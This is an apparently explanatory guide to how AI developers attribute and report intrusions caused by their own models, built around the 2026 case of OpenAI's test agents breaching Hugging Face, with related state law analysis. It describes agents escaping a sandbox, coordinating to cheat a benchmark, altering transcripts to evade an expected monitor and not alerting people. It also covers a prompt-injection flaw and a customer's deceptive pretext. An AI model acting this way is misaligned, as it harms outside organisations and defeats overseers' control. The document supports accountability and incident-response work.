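# Reporting an AI Developer's Security Incident When Its Own Model May Have Caused It, and Sharing Findings with Law Enforcement

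## What kind of incident this is, and who may need to be told

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for hacking skill before release to learn what restrictions each model will need. During 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models under test had reached the real internet and entered other organisations' computer systems. The companies describe these intrusions as unintended. Each time, the developer had to work out what it had to report, to whom and how soon, when its own model might have caused the intrusion.

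At the start, a developer seldom knows even that much. It may have an alarm from its own network, a call from an outside testing firm, or only a news item about another organization's breach. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the July intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, that it first contacted the platform as a customer to find out whether its own data was safe. Three days later, it found evidence that its own models were involved.

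Most cyber-incident laws put the duty to report on the organisation whose systems were entered, not on the source of the intrusion, so much of the law that looks relevant does not address the developer. This leaves a gap when the source is a company, which could file a report where a criminal would not. In a journalist's summary of the law, Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, made the narrower claim in the same article that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not cover these events. A month earlier, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) had released a letter to Meta calling for federal disclosure obligations for tests of the most advanced models.

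### Agents, sandboxes and capability tests

An agent is an AI model that has tools, such as a browser or a command line, and can take several steps without a person approving each one. The runs in which Anthropic's models entered outside systems took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an agent can do a lot before anyone reads what it did.

A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep a model under test away from other systems and the internet. Few sandboxes are fully sealed, because an agent often needs to install software to do its task. OpenAI's design let agents fetch packages from an internal copy of the public software libraries, and the agents got out through the server that held the copy. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that in other tests that went wrong, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had deliberately given agents live internet access, while Irregular,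 a company that runs hacking tests for several developers, had meant to cut it off but failed because of a misconfiguration. News coverage tends to call all of these escapes, but a regulator or investigator will want to know whether the model defeated a control, used a connection left open by mistake, or misused access that the testers had granted.

A capability test measures the most a model can do, rather than what it does in ordinary use. Many of the 2026 cases arose in capture-the-flag tests, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and must break into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A released model usually runs behind classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Developers often switch safeguards off for such tests because, if the classifiers stopped every attack, they wouldn't learn how capable the underlying model is or how strong its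 safeguards need to be.

"Safeguards off" can mean several things, and a developer's report should say which. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that its models ran without classifiers and the usual monitoring but kept their safety training. In its first public notice about Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) said that its models were also less likely to refuse hacking requests. Both companies add that the safeguards on their released products would have caught the behaviour. That may be right, but it rests on the companies' own assessments, and it doesn't help an organisation whose database a model has already copied. Whether the model was released also matters legally, because a rule written for products on the market may not cover a model that no customer could use.

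The table lists the 2026 disclosures in rough order of publication. Dates missing from the companies' own posts come from Reuters (2026) for Meta; from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) and CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* for OpenAI; and from programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026) for Google.

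| Public in 2026 | Developer | Systems entered or used | Date of the activity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Three organisations | From April | Anthropic |
| 4 August | OpenAI | A website (Irregular test); outside accounts and services (UK AISI test) | Not stated (Irregular); late July (UK AISI) | OpenAI |
| 5 August | Meta | One company | Not stated | Reuters |
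| After 31 August | Anthropic | Third-party systems, in a fourth incident | January | Anthropic |
| 5 September | OpenAI | A German programming wiki | About two months, including June | SiliconANGLE; Nolan |
| 23 September (announced by Australia's prime minister) | OpenAI | Australian government websites | June, for the most serious | Smalley and Greig |
| Late September | OpenAI | US government website data | Not stated | CBS News |
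| September or early October | Google | Three companies | May | Willison |

### Four causes that can look alike

An affected organisation sees commands, stolen passwords and unfamiliar network addresses, but not who gave the order. In its first public statement, quoted in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, Hugging Face said it did not know which model had powered "the attacker's agents". It might have been a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its restrictions, or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions. Both guesses assumed that an attacker had chosen the model, but the real cause was a developer's own test.

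The developer has better records, but it too has to choose between explanations, and each carries different duties.

An outsider may have attacked the developer, for instance with an employee's stolen password, and used its machines to reach others. The developer is then an affected organisation, so breach laws apply to it directly, and it may have to notify a privacy regulator and the people whose data it held. It can also go to the police as a victim. Attacks on suppliers can have a similar effect. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) is a notice about an incident at an outside supplier that affected some of OpenAI's users.

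A customer may have misused a model by instructing it to break into an organisation's systems. The offender is then a person, and the developer's best evidence is that person's account records, including payment details and the instructions they typed. The affected organisation will usually have the duty to report the breach. The developer's difficulty is determining how much it may volunteer about a customer and what the police can compel it to produce.

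An outsider may have hijacked someone else's agent by planting instructions in material the agent reads. OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025) describes a flaw of this type, found by researchers at the security firm Radware. Hidden text in an email could make a ChatGPT agent send out a user's Gmail data without the user doing anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw, and nobody confirmed that an attacker had used it. If an attacker had, the logs would have led first to an innocent user's account, and the developer would have had to consider notifying that user as well as fixing its product.

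The remaining possibility is that the model, while pursuing a task it had been given, chose a harmful or unauthorised action that no person had instructed. There is then no offender to name or customer to protect, and the evidence concerns the developer's own testing. The categories of "critical safety incidents" and "serious incidents" in the new AI laws come closest to covering this case. The developer may also face questions under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking.

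In practice, it is hard to separate what a model did on its own from what people authorised. Anthropic's testers instructed the models to attack a target they intended to be fictional, but the prompts never stated which systems were in scope. UK AISI's prompt named the permitted networks and several forbidden systems, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. Someone reading those prompts later might conclude that a person had authorised part of what followed. The causes can overlap, too. OpenAI's agents also compromised OpenAI's own research systems, so the company was both the source of an intrusion and the victim of one.

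An early label can also be wrong. On 30 July Anthropic described its three cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the model's tendency to behave as its makers intend), because the models had mistaken real systems for part of a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic restarted the models from points within the recorded runs, changed the evidence they saw and checked whether they still attacked. It concluded that the models had discounted considerable evidence that the internet was real, and that it should not have relied on what they wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed. In August the company had also found the fourth incident, in a set of test records that its first search had missed. A developer that sends an early notice does better to state what its logs show and to mark its explanation of the cause as provisional.

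### Who wants to know, and what they want

The affected organisation has the most urgent need to be told. It has to know which systems the agent entered, what it took and which passwords to change, and it can use that information long before anyone settles the cause. It may have no other way of finding out. By 30 July, Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations in its first disclosure, and neither had noticed anything. A developer may have to notify many organisations. Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI had informed more than 100. Notice can also come late. Australia's government heard about the intrusion into a Medicare data portal almost three months afterwards.

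A cybersecurity agency wants technical details that other defenders can use, such as the software flaw, the network addresses and the method. It too can work without attribution, because an unrepaired flaw in widely used software is dangerous no matter who found it first. Attribution is a finding, with a stated degree of confidence, about who or what carried out an intrusion and on whose instruction.

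A criminal investigator's main task is attribution, because a prosecution needs a defendant and usually proof of what that defendant knew or intended. The Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* reports that FBI Director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing the bureau should pursue people who create such models intending to commit a crime. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, told the newspaper that accountability would depend on what the AI companies knew and what guardrails they had. To establish this, investigators need to examine test plans, staff messages and earlier warnings, which an affected organisation has little need to see.

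An AI regulator, such as the European Commission's AI Office, focuses on the model and the developer's control over it. It will want to know which safeguards were off, whether related models behave the same way, and what the developer has changed since. It may care nearly as much about a failed break-in as about a successful one.

The public includes customers deciding whether to trust a product, outside researchers and legislators. Developers have had less settled practice for informing the public than for any other audience. When OpenAI's agents filled a dormant German wiki with notes on how to cheat in tests, the company classed the episode as misalignment, a model's failure to follow human intentions, and published nothing about it at the time. It later said, in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard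 for reporting misalignment, including cases that do not resemble traditional security incidents. On 16 September the company issued a voluntary standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected behaviour. The wiki's moderators, who had been deleting pages since June, presumably saw the episode as an intrusion.

### Duty, permission and demand

A developer can have three different legal reasons for handing over information, and it needs to know which one applies before it sends anything.

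A duty to report arises from the incident itself, whether or not anyone asks. The law specifies the type of incident, who must be told and usually a deadline, and a developer that stays silent breaks the law. Permission to share means only that the law does not forbid the disclosure. The developer may then make a voluntary disclosure, giving information to an authority without a legal demand, but it first has to check its contracts, its customers' privacy and the confidentiality of its lawyers' work. An obligation to answer arises when an authority uses compulsory process, which means a subpoena, warrant, court order or binding statutory request. The developer can contest the scope of such a demand but cannot ignore it.

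OpenAI responded differently about the wiki episode depending on who was asking. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report, which the EU's AI Act may have required, but would not say when. OpenAI confirmed the episode publicly only after Reuters reported it. Two members of Congress had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion to ask about similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, says the company refused to answer. Unlike a committee subpoena, a letter from individual members does not legally require a response.

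California's attorney general, whose office can issue subpoenas, appears to have learned more. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that the company publicly reported 27 losses of control over its agents but told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested the claim, and the higher figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The complaint, however, accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation.

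## Finding out whether the model acted on its own

Attribution is easier to get right if the developer splits it into five questions: which machines carried out the intrusion, which organisation ran them, which model was involved, whose instructions it followed, and whether the developer could have foreseen what happened. The developer should record each answer separately, because it may be certain that its own model was involved long before it can explain why.

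The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is the best-documented case. Hugging Face and OpenAI both published accounts, and two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the agents' records in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents looked for ways to cheat, got onto the internet, and found access tokens (strings that work like passwords) that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. They used these tokens to get into Hugging Face's production systems, where they took more credentials, some private data and four private code repositories.

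Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The notice of 16 July is Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The date of its later technical timeline comes from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian company noze. The "package server" is the internal machine that supplied OpenAI's agents with software.

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
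|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving notes for one another on the package server | An agent uses a customer's exposed token to look for a file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package server; at about this time an internal team notices some of the activity | Agents use more exposed tokens to create a repository |
| 26–27 June | Agents make themselves administrators of the package server; an alarm goes off, and on-call staff let the test continue | |
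| 4–7 July | Agents overload the server; responders find the compromise, rebuild the server and restart the tests | |
| 8–10 July | Agents get back onto the internet, open a new message board and collect exposed tokens | |
| 11–13 July | The tests continue | Agents enter production systems; the company locks them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | | Publishes its notice |
| 17 July | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer | |
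| 19 July | Another alarm leads staff to stop the ExploitGym runs | |
| 20 July | Finds evidence that its own agents were involved and informs Hugging Face | Confirms that the two companies' evidence matches |
| 21 July | Publishes its first statement | |
| 27 July | | Publishes its technical timeline |
| 26 August | Publishes its technical report, on the same day as METR and Redwood | |

### Which machines, and whose they were

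An investigation naturally starts with network records, which list the addresses that connected to the affected systems, the names of the servers behind them, and the times. These records show where traffic last came from, which is often not where it began. OpenAI's agents sent traffic through a machine that a customer of the cloud company Modal had set up, and they stored files in an outside account whose password had leaked. Anyone tracing the intrusion back from Hugging Face could have reached that machine and that account first, and the owners of both were victims themselves.

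Hugging Face had unusually full records of the intruder's actions. Its engineers reconstructed about 17,600 of them from logs the agent had left on a code sandbox, according to the extract in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Its investigation also turned up the name of OpenAI's package server, but a server name doesn't show whether the owner launched the attack, lost control of the machine or was uninvolved.

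The two companies made the link by comparing evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from the outside storage account, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up, and had also come across the server name and the same storage account. OpenAI writes that the shared credentials meant the companies might be investigating the same incident, and treats the other two matches as further support. That caution was sensible because stolen credentials change hands and a stranger could have used the storage account, whose password was already public, though it is unlikely that all three matches were coincidences.

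Even if the machines belong to the developer, an outsider with an employee's password could have been using them. At OpenAI, responders could tie the activity to test runs the company had launched, which was evidence against this.

A benchmark's name in the logs can also lead investigators to the wrong organisation. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the platform's statement that the maintainers of ExploitGym had no part in running the test. They had published the benchmark, and OpenAI chose to run it on its own machines.

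Reuters reported that Hugging Face had contacted law enforcement before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible, and the published dates agree. In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face said it had reported the incident to law enforcement agencies, and eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* repeats this. OpenAI found its first evidence of a link four days after that notice. The order would be in doubt only if Hugging Face had added the statement about law enforcement to the notice afterwards. Investigators may therefore have been looking for an unknown attacker while OpenAI still thought of itself as a worried customer.

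### Which model

A testing system normally gives each run an identifier, which links an action to a particular model and its settings. The credentials that agents use are less reliable for this. Many of OpenAI's research runs shared one credential for the package server, so it could not be used to tell one agent from another.

More than one model may have taken part. OpenAI names two in the Hugging Face incident: an unreleased research model, which carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a version with more safeguards. METR estimates that the research model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%, but could not rule out a small contribution from other models. Responsibility for a single theft can also be divided. For example, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent read protected data with a credential it had found on the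 agents' shared message board.

The number of models changed between the early reports and the later ones. In July, news reports citing unnamed sources said there were three. OpenAI's August report does mention a third model, but it attacked OpenAI's systems, not Hugging Face's. In a separate test on 19 July, agents running on this model, which was also unreleased, found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves administrators of the package server. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the model as a relative of Astra, OpenAI's next flagship. The July reports may have included it in their count.

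The estimated number of agents changed much more. People had believed that one or two agents attacked the platform, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face had written of "an autonomous AI agent", which fairly describes how the intrusion looked from inside the platform.

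The reported number of actions appears to have fallen. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) relayed an early figure in the tens of thousands, while the later figure is 17,600. The two may not conflict, because the later figure covers only the actions that Hugging Face recovered. noze breaks that figure down by day, with the largest share, 7,677, on 11 July. The count starts on 9 July, two days before OpenAI says Hugging Face's production systems were first compromised, because it includes the agents' earlier preparations elsewhere. A developer that publishes a number should say what it counted and when the count began.

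### Whose instructions

Investigators can seldom tell from an attacker's actions alone whether a person was in charge. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* makes this point about the July case, describing the operator's speed and autonomy as new but its actions as familiar. The prompt, the run's settings and any messages people sent during the run are better evidence.

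OpenAI's prompts were fairly clear. METR found that they told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that using another route would fail the task. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The agents' reasoning shows that they were aware of the limit. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

Agents also gave one another instructions, which makes the record harder to interpret. One agent acted as coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments through the message board. METR had software label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. For 25 of them, the reasons included a direct assignment from another agent or a division of labour. In one exchange, an agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset. A second agent refused, calling the idea social engineering, and the first complied. An investigator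 who saw only one side of such an exchange might conclude that a person was giving orders.

At least 19 agents posted cryptographic keys and sent 429 signed messages, so that others could check who had written them. A valid signature showed that a message came from the same agent as an earlier one, but not whether a person was directing that agent. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking it. To rule out human direction, an investigator has to follow each chain of assignments back to the beginning. METR traced the main message board to a single agent that had concluded its task was impossible and asked the others for ideas.

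A case from the previous year shows why the share of work a model does is a bad measure of who was in charge. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002 and attributed to the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, and Anthropic estimated that the model carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. But people chose the targets and approved the main steps, including what data to take, so this was customer misuse.

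GTG-1002's operators had also told the model that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences. Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have seen what looked like legitimate security testing. Anthropic said the model often overstated its success, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

Security researchers criticised that report because it gave outsiders little to verify. It did not name the victims or include the network addresses and file fingerprints that defenders use to search their systems for the same intruder. It also showed little of the evidence for blaming China. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold some of this, such as protecting its sources, but readers had to take the central finding on trust. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, the affected organisation could check the developer's claim against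 its own records.

### How far to trust what the model wrote

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, in what researchers call a chain of thought. This was very useful here because the agents wrote openly about cheating. METR found that they seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, even while they worked hard to disguise their actions. But a chain of thought only records what the model wrote at the time, and parts of it were wrong.

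The agents assumed, for example, that a second program would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had found the answer improperly. They spent days trying to get around this check, and broke into Hugging Face partly to learn more about it. OpenAI had never turned on such a check. An investigator who relied on the agents' account would have wrongly reported that it was part of the test.

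An agent's memory of its own conduct can be incomplete. Machines sometimes reset during the runs, which wiped an agent's recent history. One agent found messages it had written and noted that it did not remember sending them. Asking a fresh copy of the model afterwards would be even less useful, since it would have no memory of the run.

The published accounts differ on the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agent was trying to cheat by finding the benchmark's solutions, which the platform might hold, and OpenAI also describes agents looking for solutions online. METR concluded that most wanted to learn how the scoring worked. It used software to sort the reasoning of those 100 agents, and the main motive was labeled as the scorer for about 60 and as solutions or other agents' records for about 30. METR warned that the two motives often overlapped and that it had no time to check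 the labels closely. All three accounts agree that the agents were trying to pass a test, which is the part that bears on who gave the order. A company that announces a more exact motive in its first week may have to retract it.

A developer should also compare transcripts with records the agent could not reach, such as network logs or the affected organisation's own files, because agents worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. METR found altered entries in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave it, or about 7%. But OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. OpenAI may keep a deeper record than the one it gave METR, but its report does not explain the discrepancy. The altered entries METR found were small, obvious experiments, so they probably do not change the account of what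 happened, though METR could not rule out subtler ones.

A developer also can't count on agents to report each other. METR searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person. It found between three and six, and none of them alerted anyone.

### Whether the developer could have foreseen it

Whether the company foresaw the incident depends on what people there knew and when. The evidence is in earlier alarms, staff messages and training records, which look clearer afterwards than they did at the time. An investigator has to distinguish what the logs contained from what someone had read.

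Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, after an alarm, responders worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package server both as a message board and as a way into the wider network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' traffic knocked the server offline, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and reported the flaw to the software's maker. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet shortly after midnight.

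OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not appreciate the message board's significance in early July. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Both statements can be true, and together they describe a company where the people who had seen the evidence were not the people who could act on it.

The closest warning was the use of exposed Hugging Face tokens on 13 and 26 May, more than six weeks before agents began doing the same thing on a larger scale on 10 July. OpenAI states that the events of 26 May came from an unrelated research project and that it has no evidence connecting them to the July intrusion. But agents doing the same thing in an unrelated project would make the behaviour more foreseeable. The important date is when somebody at OpenAI first learned of the behaviour, which the report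 does not give.

Training records support the same conclusion, but they are weaker grounds for faulting the company. When OpenAI reviewed its training runs, it found that models had earned rewards for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, and that such probing increased during one of the runs used to train the research model. It also found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. These findings date from August and explain the behaviour well, but they do not show that anyone had connected the facts by July.

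OpenAI also estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, if it had been running. This is the company's own estimate, for a system it built after learning what to look for, but it suggests that the agents' reasoning contained a warning that someone assigned to read it could have seen.

### What METR and Redwood examined

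Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between late July and mid-August. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate: the models, the prompts, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration between agents, and whether the benchmark had contributed. The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the compromise had spread, and how well the company had investigated itself. It also covered only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May warnings and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

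Within those limits, the investigators had good access. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the models' original reasoning and a copy of the main message board, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search OpenAI's systems directly. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis.

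Other developers can learn most from how the investigators tested whether they had been given enough transcripts. OpenAI's first selection grew to about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators picked messages from the board at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one, but most of those agents were missing from the selection. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and agreed that the selection held only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied roughly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more. Without this check, they might have published confident conclusions based on less than a third of the evidence.

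They confirmed OpenAI's account on the central question. They found that the agents had started with ordinary test instructions, recognised that the attack was out of scope and carried on. They also found more organisation among the agents than a lone model could have managed. For example, some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn something.

The investigation still has weaknesses. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and one analysis understated how deceptive an agent had been. METR could not rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what is marked in the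 text. METR also says that some of its drafting and editing decisions were influenced by its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions.

A commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* posted to the forum LessWrong criticized OpenAI for setting such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access given to the US agency that investigates air crashes, required by law if necessary. Another LessWrong post, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, criticizes the company's own report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning. These are fair objections to the arrangement, but they don't undermine the basic attribution, which Hugging Face's records independently support.

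### What to keep, and why a rerun cannot replace it

An outside reviewer can check only what the developer has kept, so preservation has to start at the first alarm, well before any lawsuit or official demand. This can conflict with containment. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 message-board repositories and began rebuilding a cluster of machines. They were right to move fast, but the accounts, repositories and machines were also evidence. It is safer to copy evidence before deleting it, even if that takes a few minutes longer.

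Logs should keep the original time of each action. The transcripts METR received did not give these times, so the investigators had to estimate them and checked their estimates against 20 exact times from OpenAI. At least one set of logs should be stored where agents cannot reach it. On 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

The agents' messages to one another need the same care as their transcripts. OpenAI told METR that the 6 July rebuild erased the messages on the earlier board. But OpenAI's own report says the company preserved the old server's storage, and gives the time of the first message to the minute, so some record evidently survives. Outsiders would need to know how much, because the earlier board covers the weeks that matter most for judging what could have been foreseen.

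The developer also has to keep the exact version of the model. Companies save many versions during training, and a later one may behave differently. OpenAI had secured the files of the research model and related models by 23 July, and then found one more version on 29 July. The developer also has to keep a record of the test set-up, including the prompt, the tools, the network rules, the software versions, which safeguards were off and how much work each agent could do. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and controls of the public product. A reviewer who used the wrong set-up could therefore conclude that the model would never have caused the incident.

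Each copy should come with a digital fingerprint that will reveal later changes and a record of who made the copy, when, and who has handled it since. The timing of the copy also matters. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained the ability to alter it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered it but could not rule it out.

Training records are also worth keeping. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether misbehaviour came from particular training runs and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, by which time a company may have deleted data it saw no reason to store.

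If a developer reruns the model instead of doing some of this work, the model may well not repeat the attack. A model's output is partly random, so two runs from the same starting point diverge. The July events also depended on tens of thousands of agents running at once, some of which happened to find traces of the others. Since then, OpenAI has changed its network and Hugging Face has replaced its credentials. A responsible rerun also has to use a simulated internet, so it lacks the access to real systems that made the original harmful.

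If a rerun doesn't reproduce the attack, that is no evidence that a person was behind it. If it does, that shows the model is capable of such conduct but doesn't prove that the model acted alone in the original incident. Restarting the model from a point inside the recorded run, as Anthropic did with its own incidents, is more informative because the model has the same history as it did the first time. The developer can do this only if it has kept the recording.

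## Checking the state laws on frontier AI: California, New York and Illinois

A developer that has tied an intrusion to its own model must then check whether any law requires it to tell a government. In the United States, three state laws come closest to requiring this, because legislators wrote them for the companies that train the most capable models rather than for the organisations that get hacked. California's SB 53 is in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, too late to cover the intrusions that developers disclosed in 2026. All three laws define a reportable event in nearly the same words. Under that definition, OpenAI may well have had no duty to tell California about the Hugging Face intrusion, though the question is less clear-cut than the state has suggested.

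### Who SB 53 covers and what it counts

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, has the full text under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The duty to report applies to every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later rounds of training count towards the total. The law applies even if the developer has never released the model.

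A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers have extra duties, and the act sets civil penalties only for them. Smaller frontier developers must still report.

A critical safety incident is any one of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model), or alters or copies them, and death or bodily injury results.
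2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the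 control of its developer or user.

Press summaries have described this definition imprecisely. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* mentions deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks but leaves out deception. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation. The statute exempts incidents during an evaluation only when they involve deception that the developer designed the evaluation to elicit. A developer that relied on either summary could overlook deception, the category most likely to apply to its own model's conduct.

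### Applying the definition to Hugging Face

Nobody has reported an injury from the Hugging Face intrusion, which is enough to rule out the category on model weights, whatever the stolen files contained. Even the theft of OpenAI's most advanced model would fall outside that category if nobody got hurt. This is strange because the danger of a stolen model lies mostly in what the thief does with it later.

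The category on loss of control does not apply either, because it requires a death or bodily injury and the incident caused neither. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", and OpenAI would have had trouble denying that it had lost control of agents that spent three days attacking another company.

The intrusion partly fits the act's definition of a catastrophic risk. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are on the statutory list, but the harm was not large enough. Property under the act includes intangible property, so stolen code and data could count towards the $1 billion, though a fall in a company's share value could not. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the monetary harm as limited. The harm must also arise from a single incident, so losses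 from the year's other intrusions would not count towards the figure.

The more natural reading is that a catastrophic risk materialises only when the mass casualties or the billion-dollar loss actually happen, and Arnold and Llerena read it that way too. The wording leaves a little room to argue that harm below the threshold also counts if it came from a risk that might have reached it.

### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

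That leaves deception, where every element of the definition has to be present at once.

In July, when the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques. They also considered a more innocent explanation, that the agents had simply used every available means to finish a task. METR's August findings made that explanation less plausible by showing that the agents had disguised actions and altered transcripts to fool a checking program they believed OpenAI was running. On the evidence now public, the agents probably did use deceptive techniques against their developer.

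It is less clear that the agents did so "to subvert" OpenAI's controls or monitoring, because the phrase could refer to the aim or the result. The agents tried to get around a check they expected, which is strong evidence of aim. There is little evidence of the result, because OpenAI never ran that check and says the tampering did not affect the logs it relies on. The agents did get through the barrier between their sandbox and the internet, but they did so by exploiting the package server, which is not obviously a form of deception. Reading the phrase as referring to the aim better fits a law meant to warn the state about emerging risks. If only successful deception counted, the duty to report would apply mainly to cases the developer was least likely to notice.

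The exception for evaluations should not help OpenAI much. It covers evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception. As KQED put it, the models "were told to hack", but not to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers. Arnold and Llerena also think the exception arguably does not apply, because nobody designed the test to produce an attack on a real company.

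Deceiving the target of a hacking test is different from deceiving the company that runs the test. This weakens the argument that any hacking test elicits deception because hacking always involves some. The exception also doesn't cover conduct in training, where OpenAI's agents had begun leaving notes for one another in May. A developer that expects to rely on the exception should write down, before each test, which behaviour the test is meant to elicit.

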